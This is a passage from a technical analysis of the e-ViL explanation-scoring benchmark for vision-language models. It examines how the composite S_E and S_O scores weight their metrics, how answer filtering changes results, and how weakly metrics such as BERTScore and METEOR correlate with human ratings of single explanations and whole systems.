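The two steps give BERTScore half of the formal weight and each of the other metrics an eighth. A single harmonic mean over all five would give 35.2 instead of 45.4. *Generative Visual Commonsense Answering and Explaining with Generative Scene Graph Constructing* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes S_E in words that could mean either calculation, but its figures fit the two-step version. Its model's component scores on VCR give 47.4 with two steps and 36.8 with a single mean, and the reported score is 47.3.

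Kayser and colleagues describe the harmonic mean as the score of "an explanation", but their published values follow from each metric's average over the dataset. The difference is considerable, because a harmonic mean is zero when any component is zero. In the surfing example, the valid explanation had a SPICE score of 0 against a single reference, so scored individually it would get an S_E of 0 regardless of its scores on the other four metrics. Averaging over the dataset first hides such cases.

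### Low numbers count most

Kayser and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because it "puts more emphasis on the weaker scores". "Weaker" here means numerically lower, so a SPICE of 20 counts as weaker than a BERTScore of 87, even if 20 is good for SPICE and 87 is ordinary for BERTScore. The table shows how e-UG's automatic S_E changes when one component rises by ten points and the others stay the same.

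| Component raised by 10 | e-UG's score on VQA-X | Gain in S_E, VQA-X | Gain in S_E, e-SNLI-VE | Gain in S_E, VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 20.1 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| METEOR | 22.1 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| BERTScore | 87.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| ROUGE-L | 45.7 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| CIDEr | 74.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A small change in one of NGRAMScore's four metrics affects the score in inverse proportion to the square of that metric's current value. On VQA-X, a small change in SPICE therefore moves the score almost 14 times as much as an equal change in CIDEr. SPICE has much less influence on e-SNLI-VE, where e-UG's SPICE score is 34.5. The metrics' effective weights thus differ between datasets, and between systems on the same dataset.

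A ten-point gain would be routine for CIDEr but enormous for BERTScore, so a fairer test is to move each component across the range that the four e-ViL systems covered on VQA-X, again keeping e-UG's other scores fixed. SPICE then moves S_E by 3.2 points, CIDEr by 1.9, METEOR by 1.7, ROUGE-L by 0.6 and BERTScore by 0.3. BERTScore makes the least difference, although it has the most formal weight and is one of the two metrics that agree best with people's ratings. A perfect BERTScore of 100 would raise e-UG's S_E by only 1.6.

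These weights also depend on scaling conventions that have nothing to do with the quality of the explanations. Without the factor of 10 in CIDEr-D, e-UG's 74.1 would be 7.4, its S_E would be 26.9, and CIDEr would go from the least influential component to the most influential. BERTScore values around 80 suggest that Kayser and colleagues did not rescale the metric against randomly paired sentences. If they had, and random pairs averaged 0.70, e-UG's 87.0 would become 56.7, and one more point of raw BERTScore would add 0.8 to S_E instead of 0.1.

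An ordinary average would rank FME first on VQA-X (51.6) and put PJ-X (50.0) ahead of e-UG (49.8), mainly because FME and PJ-X have high CIDEr scores. The harmonic mean ranks e-UG first, as people did. It also reduces the effect of an inflated CIDEr. In *NLX-GPT*, Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022) report a CIDEr of 117.4 for their model on e-SNLI-VE, which was so high that they suspected e-ViL had used different word-rarity weights. Replacing it with e-UG's 85.9 would lower their model's S_E by less than a point.

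The weights matter because the metrics don't always agree. Whitehouse's thesis reports that a higher score on one metric often comes with higher scores on the others, but there are important exceptions. On VCR, FME has a higher automatic S_E than e-UG (34.8 versus 27.6), although people rated e-UG's explanations higher.

| System on VCR | ROUGE-L | METEOR | CIDEr | SPICE | BERTScore | Automatic S_E |
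|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJ-X | 20.5 | 16.4 | 19.0 | 4.5 | 78.4 | 18.4 |
| FME | 22.7 | 17.3 | 27.7 | 24.2 | 79.4 | 34.8 |
| e-UG | 22.5 | 11.8 | 32.7 | 12.6 | 79.0 | 27.6 |

FME's lead over e-UG comes entirely from SPICE and METEOR. The two models are almost level on ROUGE-L and BERTScore, and e-UG is ahead on CIDEr. With e-UG's SPICE score, FME's S_E would drop to 29.9. With e-UG's METEOR score as well, it would drop to 27.2, just below e-UG's. PJ-X is last only because of its SPICE score. With e-UG's SPICE score, its S_E would rise from 18.4 to 27.3, almost the same as e-UG's.

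On e-SNLI-VE, the order depends on a different metric, ROUGE-L. Sammani and colleagues' NLX-GPT has an S_E of 47.0 when calculated from its published component scores, compared with e-UG's 45.3. It is slightly behind on METEOR, SPICE and BERTScore but well ahead on ROUGE-L (34.2 against 27.8) and CIDEr. Replacing only its ROUGE-L score with e-UG's would lower its S_E to 45.2, just below e-UG's.

### Multiplying by accuracy

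When each answer is either right or wrong, the product S_O = S_T × S_E is the average explanation score over all questions, with explanations for wrong answers scored zero. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and its explanations for those 80 average 70 points. S_O is 0.80 × 70 = 56, which equals (80 × 70 + 20 × 0) / 100.

Kayser and colleagues wanted to avoid rewarding a system that writes a few good explanations but gets most questions wrong. On S_E alone, a system could do very well by correctly answering only the easiest tenth of the questions and explaining those answers well. S_O multiplies S_E by accuracy, so that system could score at most 10 out of 100.

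Giving zero to explanations of wrong answers assumes that those explanations are always false, which Kayser and colleagues call a simplification. The assumption mostly fits the definition of validity used here, since true facts about a photograph should not give enough reason for a false answer. Sammani and colleagues show a model answering "no" to "Is it raining?" and explaining that the ground is wet and the sky is grey. Those details may well be true, but they support "yes", so zero is a reasonable score. An overlap metric could still give the explanation credit, because it would compare it with references written for "yes", which could easily mention the wet ground too.

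The assumption is less safe when answers are marked unreliably. Whitehouse and colleagues examined errors on two other datasets, OK-VQA and A-OKVQA, whose questions require outside knowledge. Some "wrong" answers differed from the accepted ones only in spacing or in being singular or plural. They also scored one randomly chosen human answer to each A-OKVQA question against the other nine, and the average was 57.3 out of 100. A model could therefore give an answer that many people would accept, explain it well and still receive little or no credit.

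S_O also depends on how researchers mark answers. UMAE writes free-form answers, so Whitehouse and colleagues had to match them to A-OKVQA's multiple-choice options. Accuracy on the validation set was 74.6% when they took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, and 65.7% when they took the option whose word vectors were closest to the written answer. If UMAE's S_E stayed at 50.8, S_O would be 37.9 under the first method and 33.4 under the second. In practice S_E would change too, because a different set of explanations would count towards it.

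Because S_O is a product, a high score on one factor can also offset a low score on the other. On VCR, UMAE has an automatic S_O of 22.8, compared with 19.3 for e-UG. UMAE answered only 56.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 69.8% for e-UG, but its S_E was higher, at 40.3 against 27.6. A reader who sees only S_O would not know that the higher-scoring system gets 13 more questions in every hundred wrong. UMAE's lead also depends on its SPICE score, which is 26.5 compared with 12.6 for e-UG. If UMAE had e-UG's SPICE score and everything else stayed the same, its S_O would be 18.9, which is lower than e-UG's.

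The human S_O has the same weakness, and accuracy often accounts for most of the change in it. On VCR, it rises from 20.6 for PJ-X to 45.5 for e-UG, a factor of 2.2. Accuracy rises by a factor of 1.8 and the human S_E by only 1.2, so the explanations improved, but much less than the overall score did. Kayser and colleagues report S_T and S_E beside S_O, so readers can see this.

### Filtered and unfiltered scores

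Sammani and colleagues named two ways of choosing which explanations to score. Unfiltered scores, which Park and colleagues used for PJ-X and Wu and Mooney used for FME, cover every explanation, whether or not the answer is right. Filtered scores, used in e-ViL, cover only the explanations of correct answers. Filtering raises NLX-GPT's score, but by very different amounts. The NGRAMScores below are calculated from its published components.

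| Dataset | NGRAMScore, filtered | NGRAMScore, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-X | 34.2 | 31.5 |
| e-SNLI-VE | 33.1 | 32.0 |
| VCR | 20.6 | 14.1 |

For VCR, Sammani and colleagues also report an unfiltered BERTScore, so the full composite can be calculated. The automatic S_E is 32.8 with the filter and 23.9 without it.

One might expect the metrics to penalise explanations of wrong answers by themselves, since the references justify the right ones. They do so only in part. Ge, Subramanian and colleagues (2023), in *From Wrong To Right*, developed ReVisE, a method in which a model repeatedly revises its answer and explanation. They published separate scores for the items that their model had first answered incorrectly. Combining the components with the e-ViL formula gives the following:

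| Dataset | Automatic S_E, correct answers | Automatic S_E, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-X | 49.6 | 34.0 |
| e-SNLI-VE | 48.3 | 43.9 |
| VCR | 38.5 | 30.2 |

The comparison is rough because the figures for correct answers are for ReVisE, those for wrong answers are for the model before any revision, and the two groups of questions probably differ in difficulty. Even so, a drop of four points on e-SNLI-VE is small for a task with only three possible labels. One likely reason is that explanations there often repeat the hypothesis inside a stock phrase, such as "just because … does not mean", which Sammani and colleagues mention as a common pattern. A model can therefore reproduce much of the reference's wording and still defend the wrong label. One reason Whitehouse and colleagues give for filtering is that explanations of wrong answers may get high overlap scores when they deserve a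 penalty.

Filtering is straightforward when the answer is a label or an option in a list, but harder on VCR when the model writes a whole sentence. Sammani and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "no, this person does not live in this house" when the reference answer is that the person is a visitor. They counted an answer as correct if its BERTScore against the reference was at least 0.92, and Yuan and colleagues adopted the same threshold.

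This filter therefore selects answers that resemble the reference answer. In VCR, the same person wrote the reference answer and its explanation, so a model that comes close to the wording of one may also come close to the other. That, along with the removal of answers that are actually wrong, could help explain why filtering makes such a large difference to NLX-GPT on this dataset.

Yuan and colleagues also asked people to rate explanations from their own model with and without the filter. With it, people rated 63.1% of the explanations "yes" and 5.4% "no". Without it, "weak yes" and "weak no" became more common, but the share of "no" ratings stayed small. A BERTScore below 0.92 is evidently a poor predictor that people will reject an explanation outright. S_O sets the scores of all such explanations to zero, which is much harsher than the ratings people gave.

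### Different items for different models

Filtering makes each system's test items depend on which questions it answers correctly. Suppose two systems write identical explanations for 60 easy questions, with an average score of 50. The first system gets the other 40 questions wrong. The second also answers 20 hard questions correctly, and its explanations for those average 35. Its S_E is 46.3, lower than the first system's 50, even though it did just as well on the easy questions and better on the hard ones. S_O ranks the second system higher, 37 to 30, which is a good reason to report the product as well.

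Kayser and colleagues knew that they were rating systems on different items. They considered using only questions that every system had answered correctly, but a future system might fail some of those questions, which would make the benchmark hard to reuse. The selection would also favour questions that the weakest system could answer. For the human ratings, they instead shuffled each test set once and gave raters, for each system, the first 300 items in that order that it had answered correctly, so that the samples overlapped as much as possible. The automatic scores cover all of a system's correct answers, without matching items across systems.

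Whitehouse and colleagues rescored the explanations on only the 770 A-OKVQA questions that all three of their systems had answered correctly. The baseline consists of two separately trained versions of OFA, one for answers and one for explanations. OFA is the pretrained model on which they built UMAE.

| System | Automatic S_E, own correct answers | Automatic S_E, 770 shared items |
|---|---|---|
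| Separate OFA models | 48.3 | 42.4 |
| UMAE, trained on A-OKVQA only | 50.2 | 45.8 |
| UMAE, trained on several datasets | 50.8 | 46.8 |

The order stays the same, and the lead of the best UMAE model over the baseline grows from 2.5 points to 4.4. Whitehouse and colleagues take this as support for their model. But every score falls, which is odd because questions that all three systems can answer should, if anything, be easier.

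The change of items can hardly explain the drop. The validation set has about 1,100 questions and the best UMAE model answered about three quarters of them correctly, so the 770 shared items make up around nine tenths of those it was previously scored on. Its ROUGE-L fell from 52.6 to 49.5. For the removed items alone to cause this, their explanations would have had to average about 80 or more. Some other part of the procedure probably changed as well, which may partly explain the wider gap. The systems can still be compared within the shared set if they all went through the same procedure.

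A shared set of questions that every system answered correctly works best when the systems have similar ability. The three systems on A-OKVQA all had accuracies between 73% and 75%, so they lost few questions. For the four e-ViL systems on VCR, the set could include at most 39% of the questions, because PJ-X answered only that many correctly. Adding another system could shrink the set further and change the other systems' scores, so later researchers would need the original systems' individual answers and explanations to repeat the comparison.

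## Correlations with human ratings of single explanations

The composite's weights matter only if its metrics reflect explanation quality. Kayser and colleagues tested this by comparing each metric with their crowd workers' ratings of individual explanations. They sampled 300 explanations from each of four systems on each of three datasets, then dropped 34 of the 3,600 because all three workers had answered the question wrongly. For the remaining 3,566, they computed Spearman's rank correlation between the average human rating and each of ten metrics: the composite's five, four versions of BLEU (which match sequences of up to one, two, three or four words), and BLEURT. Like BERTScore, BLEURT uses a neural network to compare a text with a reference, but its developers trained it to imitate human ratings.

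| Metric | All datasets | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |
| METEOR | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 |
| BLEURT | 0.248 | 0.338 | 0.208 | 0.128 |
| CIDEr | 0.245 | 0.404 | 0.133 | 0.093 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.238 | 0.399 | 0.131 | 0.050 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.236 | 0.412 | 0.142 | 0.034 |
| SPICE | 0.235 | 0.407 | 0.162 | 0.116 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.224 | 0.383 | 0.139 | 0.039 |
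| BLEU-1 | 0.222 | 0.396 | 0.123 | 0.032 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |

All the correlations are positive, but Kayser and colleagues describe even the highest pooled value as relatively low. BERTScore and METEOR have the highest correlations on the pooled data and on VQA-X. BLEURT has the highest on e-SNLI-VE but the lowest of the ten metrics on VQA-X. On VCR, METEOR comes fourth, behind BERTScore, BLEURT and SPICE. With about 1,190 explanations per dataset, each coefficient has a margin of error of roughly ±0.05, so many of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The table has no row for NGRAMScore or the automatic S_E, so the study does not show how well the composite tracks the ratings.

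Kayser and colleagues count a correlation as significant only if p is below 0.001, meaning that unrelated scores would produce one this strong less than once in a thousand samples. On VCR, the four BLEU scores, ROUGE-L and CIDEr do not meet this threshold. With this sample size, a coefficient has to reach about 0.095 to be significant. CIDEr's coefficient is 0.093, with a p-value of about 0.0013, so it would easily meet the more common threshold of p < 0.05, which requires a coefficient of only about 0.057. ROUGE-L's coefficient of 0.050 is too low for either threshold. These calculations treat the explanations as independent, but many of them concern the same images and questions, so the results are probably somewhat less certain than they look. Significance only means that a relation probably exists, and a correlation of 0.093 is too weak to be of much use even if it is real.

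### What a coefficient of 0.29 is worth

Suppose someone draws two explanations at random and uses a metric to guess which one people rated higher. If the metric and the ratings follow a joint bell curve after rescaling, the rank correlation ρ determines how often the guess is right:

- r = 2 × sin(πρ / 6)
- Share of correct guesses = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

On the pooled data, BERTScore's correlation with human ratings is ρ = 0.293 and r = 0.306. It orders about 60% of pairs the same way as the human ratings, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This share is approximate because the average of three ratings on a four-point scale can take only ten values, and it applies only to pairs with different ratings.

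| Metric and data | Rank correlation | Correct guesses in 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR, VQA-X | 0.438 | 65 |
| BERTScore, all datasets | 0.293 | 60 |
| BLEURT, e-SNLI-VE | 0.208 | 57 |
| BERTScore, VCR | 0.138 | 55 |
| ROUGE-L, VCR | 0.050 | 52 |

Even the best metric on the easiest dataset gets about a third of the pairs wrong. The metrics are more useful for sorting large batches. Under the same assumptions, about 71% of the explanations in the top tenth by BERTScore would have an above-average rating, compared with 50% of explanations picked at random. Sorting this way could help someone raise the share of better-rated explanations in a training set, but a score is weak evidence of any particular explanation's quality.

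The random pairs usually come from different questions, but a developer more often wants to know which of two explanations of the same question is better. Kayser and colleagues do not report a correlation for that case. It could be higher, because some references are easier to match than others, which adds noise when comparing explanations of different questions. But it could also be lower, because some questions may be easy both to explain well and to explain in the reference's words. That would raise the correlation across questions without helping a developer choose between two explanations of the same question.

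The same metrics correlate much more strongly with human ratings on tasks where the input largely determines what the text should contain. In translation, Zhang and colleagues report Pearson correlations of about 0.62 to 0.73, depending on the source language, between one version of BERTScore and human ratings of single sentences. Shimorina (2018), in *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, studied nine systems that turn database facts into sentences. Its design was close to e-ViL's, with three crowd ratings per text and Spearman's coefficient. METEOR correlated at 0.73 with ratings of whether the text conveyed the facts, and the other pairings of metric and human criterion had correlations between 0.49 and 0.59.

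Ambsdorf relied on METEOR and BERTScore because of the e-ViL correlations, but warned that small differences in these scores are little evidence of which model explains better. The warning is sensible because those correlations are low.

### Why the metrics do better on VQA-X than on VCR

Kayser and colleagues suggest that explanations in VCR are more complex or speculative, so there are more ways to explain the same thing. In one of their examples, the question is what person 1 is doing, and the answer is that he is confronting person 3. The reference explanation is that person 3 looks uncomfortable and person 1 looks unhappy. RVT's explanation is that person 1 is looking at person 3 "with a look of anger on his face". If the picture shows this, it's a good reason, but its wording has little in common with the reference.

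VQA-X allows less variety in explanations. For example, when asked what sport some people are playing, all four systems mention someone holding a racket, as the reference does. If most good explanations use the same few words, an explanation that lacks one of them is more likely to be bad.

Other differences between the datasets probably contribute. VQA-X has more references for each test item than VCR, so a good explanation is more likely to match one of them. People also rated the VQA-X references higher, which makes similarity to them a better sign of quality.

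The higher correlation on VQA-X may also overstate how well the metrics detect claims that the picture contradicts. Many VQA-X explanations can be guessed without the picture, and when the most common wording is usually right, a metric can match human ratings just by scoring that wording highly.

The e-SNLI-VE example about flying kites at the beach shows how the scores can be misleading. The reference explanation is "construction site is different from the beach". According to Kayser and colleagues, only e-UG describes the image accurately and justifies the answer, by explaining that people cannot be flying kites while standing on a street. That sentence shares no words with the reference, so its ROUGE-L score is 0. PJ-X's nonsensical sentence about "flying and flying" shares the word "the" and scores about 0.12.

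### Noise, filtering and pooling

Human ratings are noisy, so no metric can correlate perfectly with their average. The highest correlation a metric could reach, called the noise ceiling, depends on how much the raters agree. Kayser and colleagues do not report this agreement, so the ceiling for their study is unknown, but results from text explanations give a plausible range.

These studies measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) first had crowd workers rate human-written explanations on a seven-point scale, and alpha was 0.139. They then trained graduate students, who had to pass a qualification test, and alpha rose to 0.721. The ratings that Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021) collected for *A Study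 of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* had an alpha of 0.377 after they removed the explanations on which raters disagreed most.

If alpha (a) is treated as the reliability of a single rater, the average of three raters has a reliability of 3a / (1 + 2a). The ceiling is the square root of that, and dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling estimates what it would be without rating noise:

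| Assumed alpha | Ceiling | BERTScore, all datasets (0.293) | BERTScore, VQA-X (0.431) | BERTScore, VCR (0.138) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.139 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 0.377 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| 0.721 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.15 |

Noise could therefore hide a fairly strong relation on VQA-X, but it could do so on VCR only if the VCR raters agreed even less than the crowd workers in the first row. The raters in e-ViL probably agreed more than those workers, because they had to answer the question correctly before their ratings counted, and they were judging machine-written explanations, some of them absurd. Raters tend to agree more about machine-written explanations than about human ones. In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) had three people judge both kinds on two text datasets, and agreement was much lower on the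 human ones.

Filtering also lowers the correlations, because the study covers only explanations of correct answers and so leaves out many of the worst explanations. Those also tend to have lower metric scores, so including them would make it easier for a metric to separate good explanations from bad ones. If BERTScore values were spread 20% more widely and the underlying relation stayed the same, the pooled correlation would rise from 0.293 to about 0.35. But much of the gain would come from telling right answers from wrong ones, which accuracy already measures. The filtered correlation is the relevant one for judging a filtered S_E.

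Pooling the datasets, by contrast, raises the correlation for all ten metrics above the average of their three separate correlations. BERTScore's separate correlations average 0.253, compared with 0.293 for the pooled data, and for ROUGE-L the figures are 0.193 and 0.238. This is probably because VQA-X has the highest human ratings (an average of 66.8 across the four systems, compared with 61.6 on e-SNLI-VE and 59.5 on VCR) and also tends to have high metric scores. A metric's pooled correlation can therefore rise because it scores VQA-X explanations above VCR ones, even if it doesn't distinguish good explanations from bad ones within either dataset. The results for SPICE fit this explanation, since it gives every system a higher score on e-SNLI-VE than on VQA-X and its pooled correlation is barely above the average (0.235 compared with 0.228). Researchers normally compare explanations within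 a dataset, so the correlations for each dataset are a better guide than the often-quoted pooled figure of 0.29.

### Explanations of text

Studies of text-only tasks help show whether the low correlations occur only with pictures. Clinciu and colleagues asked 85 people to explain three Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others. One network showed how a burglary or an earthquake might set off an alarm. Other people rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness (how relevant the information is) and clarity. BERTScore and BLEURT correlated better with these ratings than BLEU and ROUGE did.

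However, this comparison was easier than the one in e-ViL. Clinciu and colleagues wanted examples whose quality most people would agree on, so they removed any explanation whose numbers of good and bad ratings differed by no more than one. This left 142 explanations, all written by people. Good and bad explanations are easier to tell apart without the borderline cases, so the correlations may not hold for those cases.

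Huang, Kwak and An (2023), in *Chain of Explanation*, applied the same rule to machine-written explanations of why a tweet is implicitly hateful. Their Spearman correlations include NUBIA, which uses several neural models to estimate how interchangeable two sentences are:

| Metric | Informativeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| NUBIA | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| BERTScore | 0.34 | 0.26 |
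| ROUGE-L | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| METEOR | 0.29 | 0.17 |

Only 68 of the 100 sampled explanations passed the filter, and agreement on those was still only 0.35 by Krippendorff's alpha. With so few items, the 95% interval for BERTScore's correlation with informativeness runs from about 0.10 to 0.54, and BLEURT's from about 0.29 to 0.66. BLEURT and NUBIA lead here, which suggests that more elaborate neural metrics may do better, but the sample is too small to confirm this, and BLEURT does not consistently lead in e-ViL.

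A single overall rating can hide which qualities a metric tracks. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck*, had people separately judge the grammar, sufficiency and conciseness of explanations for answers to commonsense questions. They compared the votes across ranges of BLEU and BERTScore. Both metrics were consistent with the votes on grammar but clearly inconsistent with those on sufficiency and conciseness. People approved of many explanations with low BLEU scores, and this also happened with BERTScore to a lesser degree.

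This finding is more secure for sufficiency than for grammar. Li and colleagues present the comparison as a chart without coefficients, and most of their systems scored close to the maximum of 3 for grammar, which leaves little variation for a metric to track. The exception was BottleSum, which stitches together fragments of a longer text. It averaged 1.95 for grammar, compared with 2.88 for the language model whose output it cut up. Yet its BERTScore (84.75 against 84.38) and BLEU score were both slightly higher than that model's. In at least this case, the metrics also failed to reflect a large drop in grammar.

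Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, compared averages for whole systems instead of single explanations. They collected 500 crowd ratings for each of seven systems that explain whether one sentence follows from another. The systems differed by up to 10.17 points on BLEU and 0.31 on BLEURT, but people did not judge explanations from the highest- and lowest-scoring systems correct at significantly different rates. The human-written references did no better than the systems. Schuff and colleagues discarded about a third of the responses because workers had rushed them, so the study could have missed modest differences, but researchers would usually present a gap of ten BLEU points as clear progress.

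The text studies make it unlikely that images alone cause the low e-ViL correlations. In the hate speech study, BERTScore and the overlap metrics correlate with informativeness at around 0.3, although the input is text and the explanations are short. Kunz and colleagues observe that valid reasons vary for text too.

The ranking of metrics carries over less well. Clinciu and colleagues found a clear advantage for embedding metrics over overlap metrics, but in e-ViL, METEOR does about as well as BERTScore. The raters also used different criteria. Those in Clinciu's study rated informativeness and clarity, which a false explanation can still have, while e-ViL's raters judged whether the explanation justifies the answer, given the image. None of the text studies can show how metrics score false claims about a picture.

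### The gap since 2021

Nobody appears to have repeated the e-ViL study with the vision-language models of 2025 or 2026. Its coefficients come from short explanations by systems that often failed in obvious ways. Raters marked between 7% and 14% of each system's explanations as nonsensical, and a metric can sometimes detect those because they look unlike anything a person would write. Current models rarely produce such explanations, and their bad ones more often contain a false detail or lack a step. Their explanations also vary more in length, so the correlations could well be lower today. If raters also agree less about better explanations, as they did in the study by Kunz and colleagues, the noise ceiling would be lower too.

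The closest recent evidence concerns captions, and it is mixed. *VCRScore* (2025), which is unrelated to the VCR dataset, compares metrics with human ratings of captions written by several models and by people. Metrics that count shared words correlated weakly with the ratings. BERTScore correlated more strongly, as did CLIPScore, which compares a caption with the picture itself.

*GroundCap* (2025) reports weaker results for captions that tie their phrases to particular objects in the image. BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L had correlations with people's ratings of at most about 0.2 in either direction. The strongest correlation was negative, as captions with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to get slightly lower ratings for the accuracy of their descriptions. Even a new metric that combines METEOR with a check on the objects had correlations below 0.08. These results may not apply to explanations,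 which have to justify an answer as well as describe a scene, but they suggest that the modest positive correlations of 2021 may not hold for newer text about images.

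## Whether metrics and people rank whole systems alike

A metric can score single explanations unreliably and still rank systems correctly. Researchers mostly use these metrics to compare systems by their average scores over thousands of explanations. The low correlations for single explanations therefore don't settle whether such comparisons are sound.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

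Part of a metric's error is random. An explanation can score too high or too low because its wording happens to match the reference or differ from it. Averaging over many explanations largely cancels these errors. It does not reduce the rest of the error, which is bias. A biased metric consistently scores one system's explanations too high or too low, perhaps because of their length or style.

Suppose system A's explanations are 5 points better on average than system B's on a 100-point scale, and the metric's scores for each system have a standard deviation of 25 points. The table shows how often A would get the higher average, first with an unbiased metric and then with one that scores all of B's explanations 8 points too high.

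| Explanations scored per system | A ahead, unbiased metric | A ahead, biased metric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 47% |
| 300 | 99% | 7% |
| 2,000 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

With the biased metric, a larger test set only makes the wrong ranking more certain.

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, took pairs of translation or summarisation systems that people had rated and checked how often a metric favoured the wrong one. They then resampled the data to estimate how much of the error was bias. Across 1,324 pairs of translation systems, BERTScore was wrong for 10.2%, and bias accounted for 8.6 percentage points of that. It was about as accurate as 600 human judgements per system, since human ratings are also unreliable in small numbers. Across 136 pairs of summarisation systems, METEOR and a version of ROUGE were wrong for 29.6%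 and BERTScore for 33.0%, almost entirely because of bias. These estimates assume that human ratings are right on average.

Explanations are probably more like summaries than translations, because two good explanations, like two good summaries, may differ in content. A system can therefore consistently mention the setting rather than the action, for example, which makes its explanations less similar to the references without making them worse.

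### The four e-ViL systems

The *e-ViL* results allow a direct test, because Kayser and colleagues published a human and an automatic S_E for each of their four systems.

| System | VQA-X, human | VQA-X, automatic | e-SNLI-VE, human | e-SNLI-VE, automatic | VCR, human | VCR, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJ-X | 65.4 | 42.1 | 59.6 | 38.4 | 52.7 | 18.4 |
| FME | 63.2 | 43.7 | 58.5 | 40.6 | 58.5 | 34.8 |
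| RVT | 67.1 | 39.1 | 59.4 | 44.0 | 61.8 | 26.3 |
| e-UG | 71.5 | 45.4 | 68.9 | 45.3 | 65.1 | 27.6 |

The rank correlation between human ratings and the automatic score is 0.2 on VQA-X, 0.4 on e-SNLI-VE and 0.4 on VCR. For n systems without ties, it equals 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a system's two ranks. On VQA-X, RVT is second and FME last of the four systems by human ratings, and they swap places by the automatic score. The other two systems keep their places, so Σd² is 8 and the correlation is 1 − 48/60. On VCR, FME is first by the automatic score and third by human ratings.

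These coefficients are low, but four systems are too few for statistical inference. Nine of the 24 possible orders would give a correlation of 0.4 or more with the human ranking, so an automatic score that ranked the systems at random would do at least this well 37.5% of the time.

The human ranking is uncertain too. If the average rating per explanation has a standard deviation of about 30 points, the difference between two systems' mean ratings, with 300 explanations each, has a margin of error of about ±5 points. On e-SNLI-VE, for example, PJ-X and RVT are 0.2 points apart, so their order could easily be due to chance.

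The four systems form 18 pairs across the three datasets, and the human scores differ by more than 5 points in nine of them. The automatic S_E orders eight of those nine pairs as people did, but only three of the nine closer pairs. This is some evidence that S_E can detect large differences, but seven of the nine pairs with large differences include e-UG, so its lead accounts for much of the agreement. In Kayser and colleagues' own tests, which pool the datasets, e-UG is significantly better than each of the other systems, and RVT is better than PJ-X.

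The automatic score clearly misranks only one pair of systems, FME and e-UG on VCR, but that error is large enough to change which system ranks first overall. Averaged over the three datasets, the automatic S_E is 39.7 for FME and 39.4 for e-UG, while the human scores are 60.1 and 68.5. Raters marked 13.7% of FME's explanations as nonsensical, the highest share of the four systems, compared with 7.4% for e-UG.

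The same calculation for each metric gives very different results:

| Score | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| SPICE | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| METEOR | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| CIDEr | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

On VQA-X, CIDEr almost reverses the human ranking of systems, although its correlation with ratings of single explanations was 0.40. On VCR, where that correlation was only 0.09, it reproduces the human ranking exactly. With four systems, either result could be luck, but agreement on single explanations doesn't guarantee agreement on systems.

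A metric bias toward the dataset's usual phrasing could explain the VQA-X result. PJ-X and FME write their explanations with an LSTM, an older kind of network, while RVT and e-UG use GPT-2, which was pretrained on a large body of general text. Both LSTM systems score higher on CIDEr and ROUGE-L than both GPT-2 systems, although people ranked the GPT-2 systems higher. The LSTM systems may have stayed closer to the usual phrasing, which raises scores on these two metrics.

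### Three versions of OFA-X

A cleaner test compares versions of one system under one rating procedure. In *Harnessing the Power of Multi-task Pre-training*, Plüster, Ambsdorf and colleagues (2022) trained the OFA model to write an answer, the word "because" and an explanation, and called the result OFA-X. On VCR, people rated three versions: a large model with about 470 million parameters, a huge one with about 900 million, and a multi-task model of the large size trained on all three e-ViL datasets together.

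| Version on VCR | Accuracy | BERTScore | Human S_E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 71.2 | 79.8 | 68.9 |
| Huge | 74.9 | 79.5 | 77.8 |
| Multi-task | 62.0 | 79.3 | 77.3 |

Plüster and colleagues used BERTScore to decide which version to send to raters, and chose the large model, which people rated lowest. They also had the huge model rated to check whether its better accuracy came with better explanations. The huge model's 8.9-point lead is well outside the margin of error estimated above.

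The difference in BERTScore is small but unlikely to be random. The averages for the large and huge models each cover roughly 18,000 explanations, and they differ by 0.3 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of that difference is about 0.05. The error therefore looks like bias, which more test items would not remove.

Differences in the questions don't explain it either. The multi-task model answered fewer questions correctly, so raters may have seen its explanations for easier questions. But the huge model answered more questions correctly than the large one, and people still rated the huge model's explanations higher.

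Using all five metrics would still have ranked the multi-task model below the large model, which scores higher on each one. Under the e-ViL formula, the large model's automatic S_E is 32.6 and the multi-task model's is 30.9. The large model may score higher because a model trained only on VCR picks up more of that dataset's phrasing.

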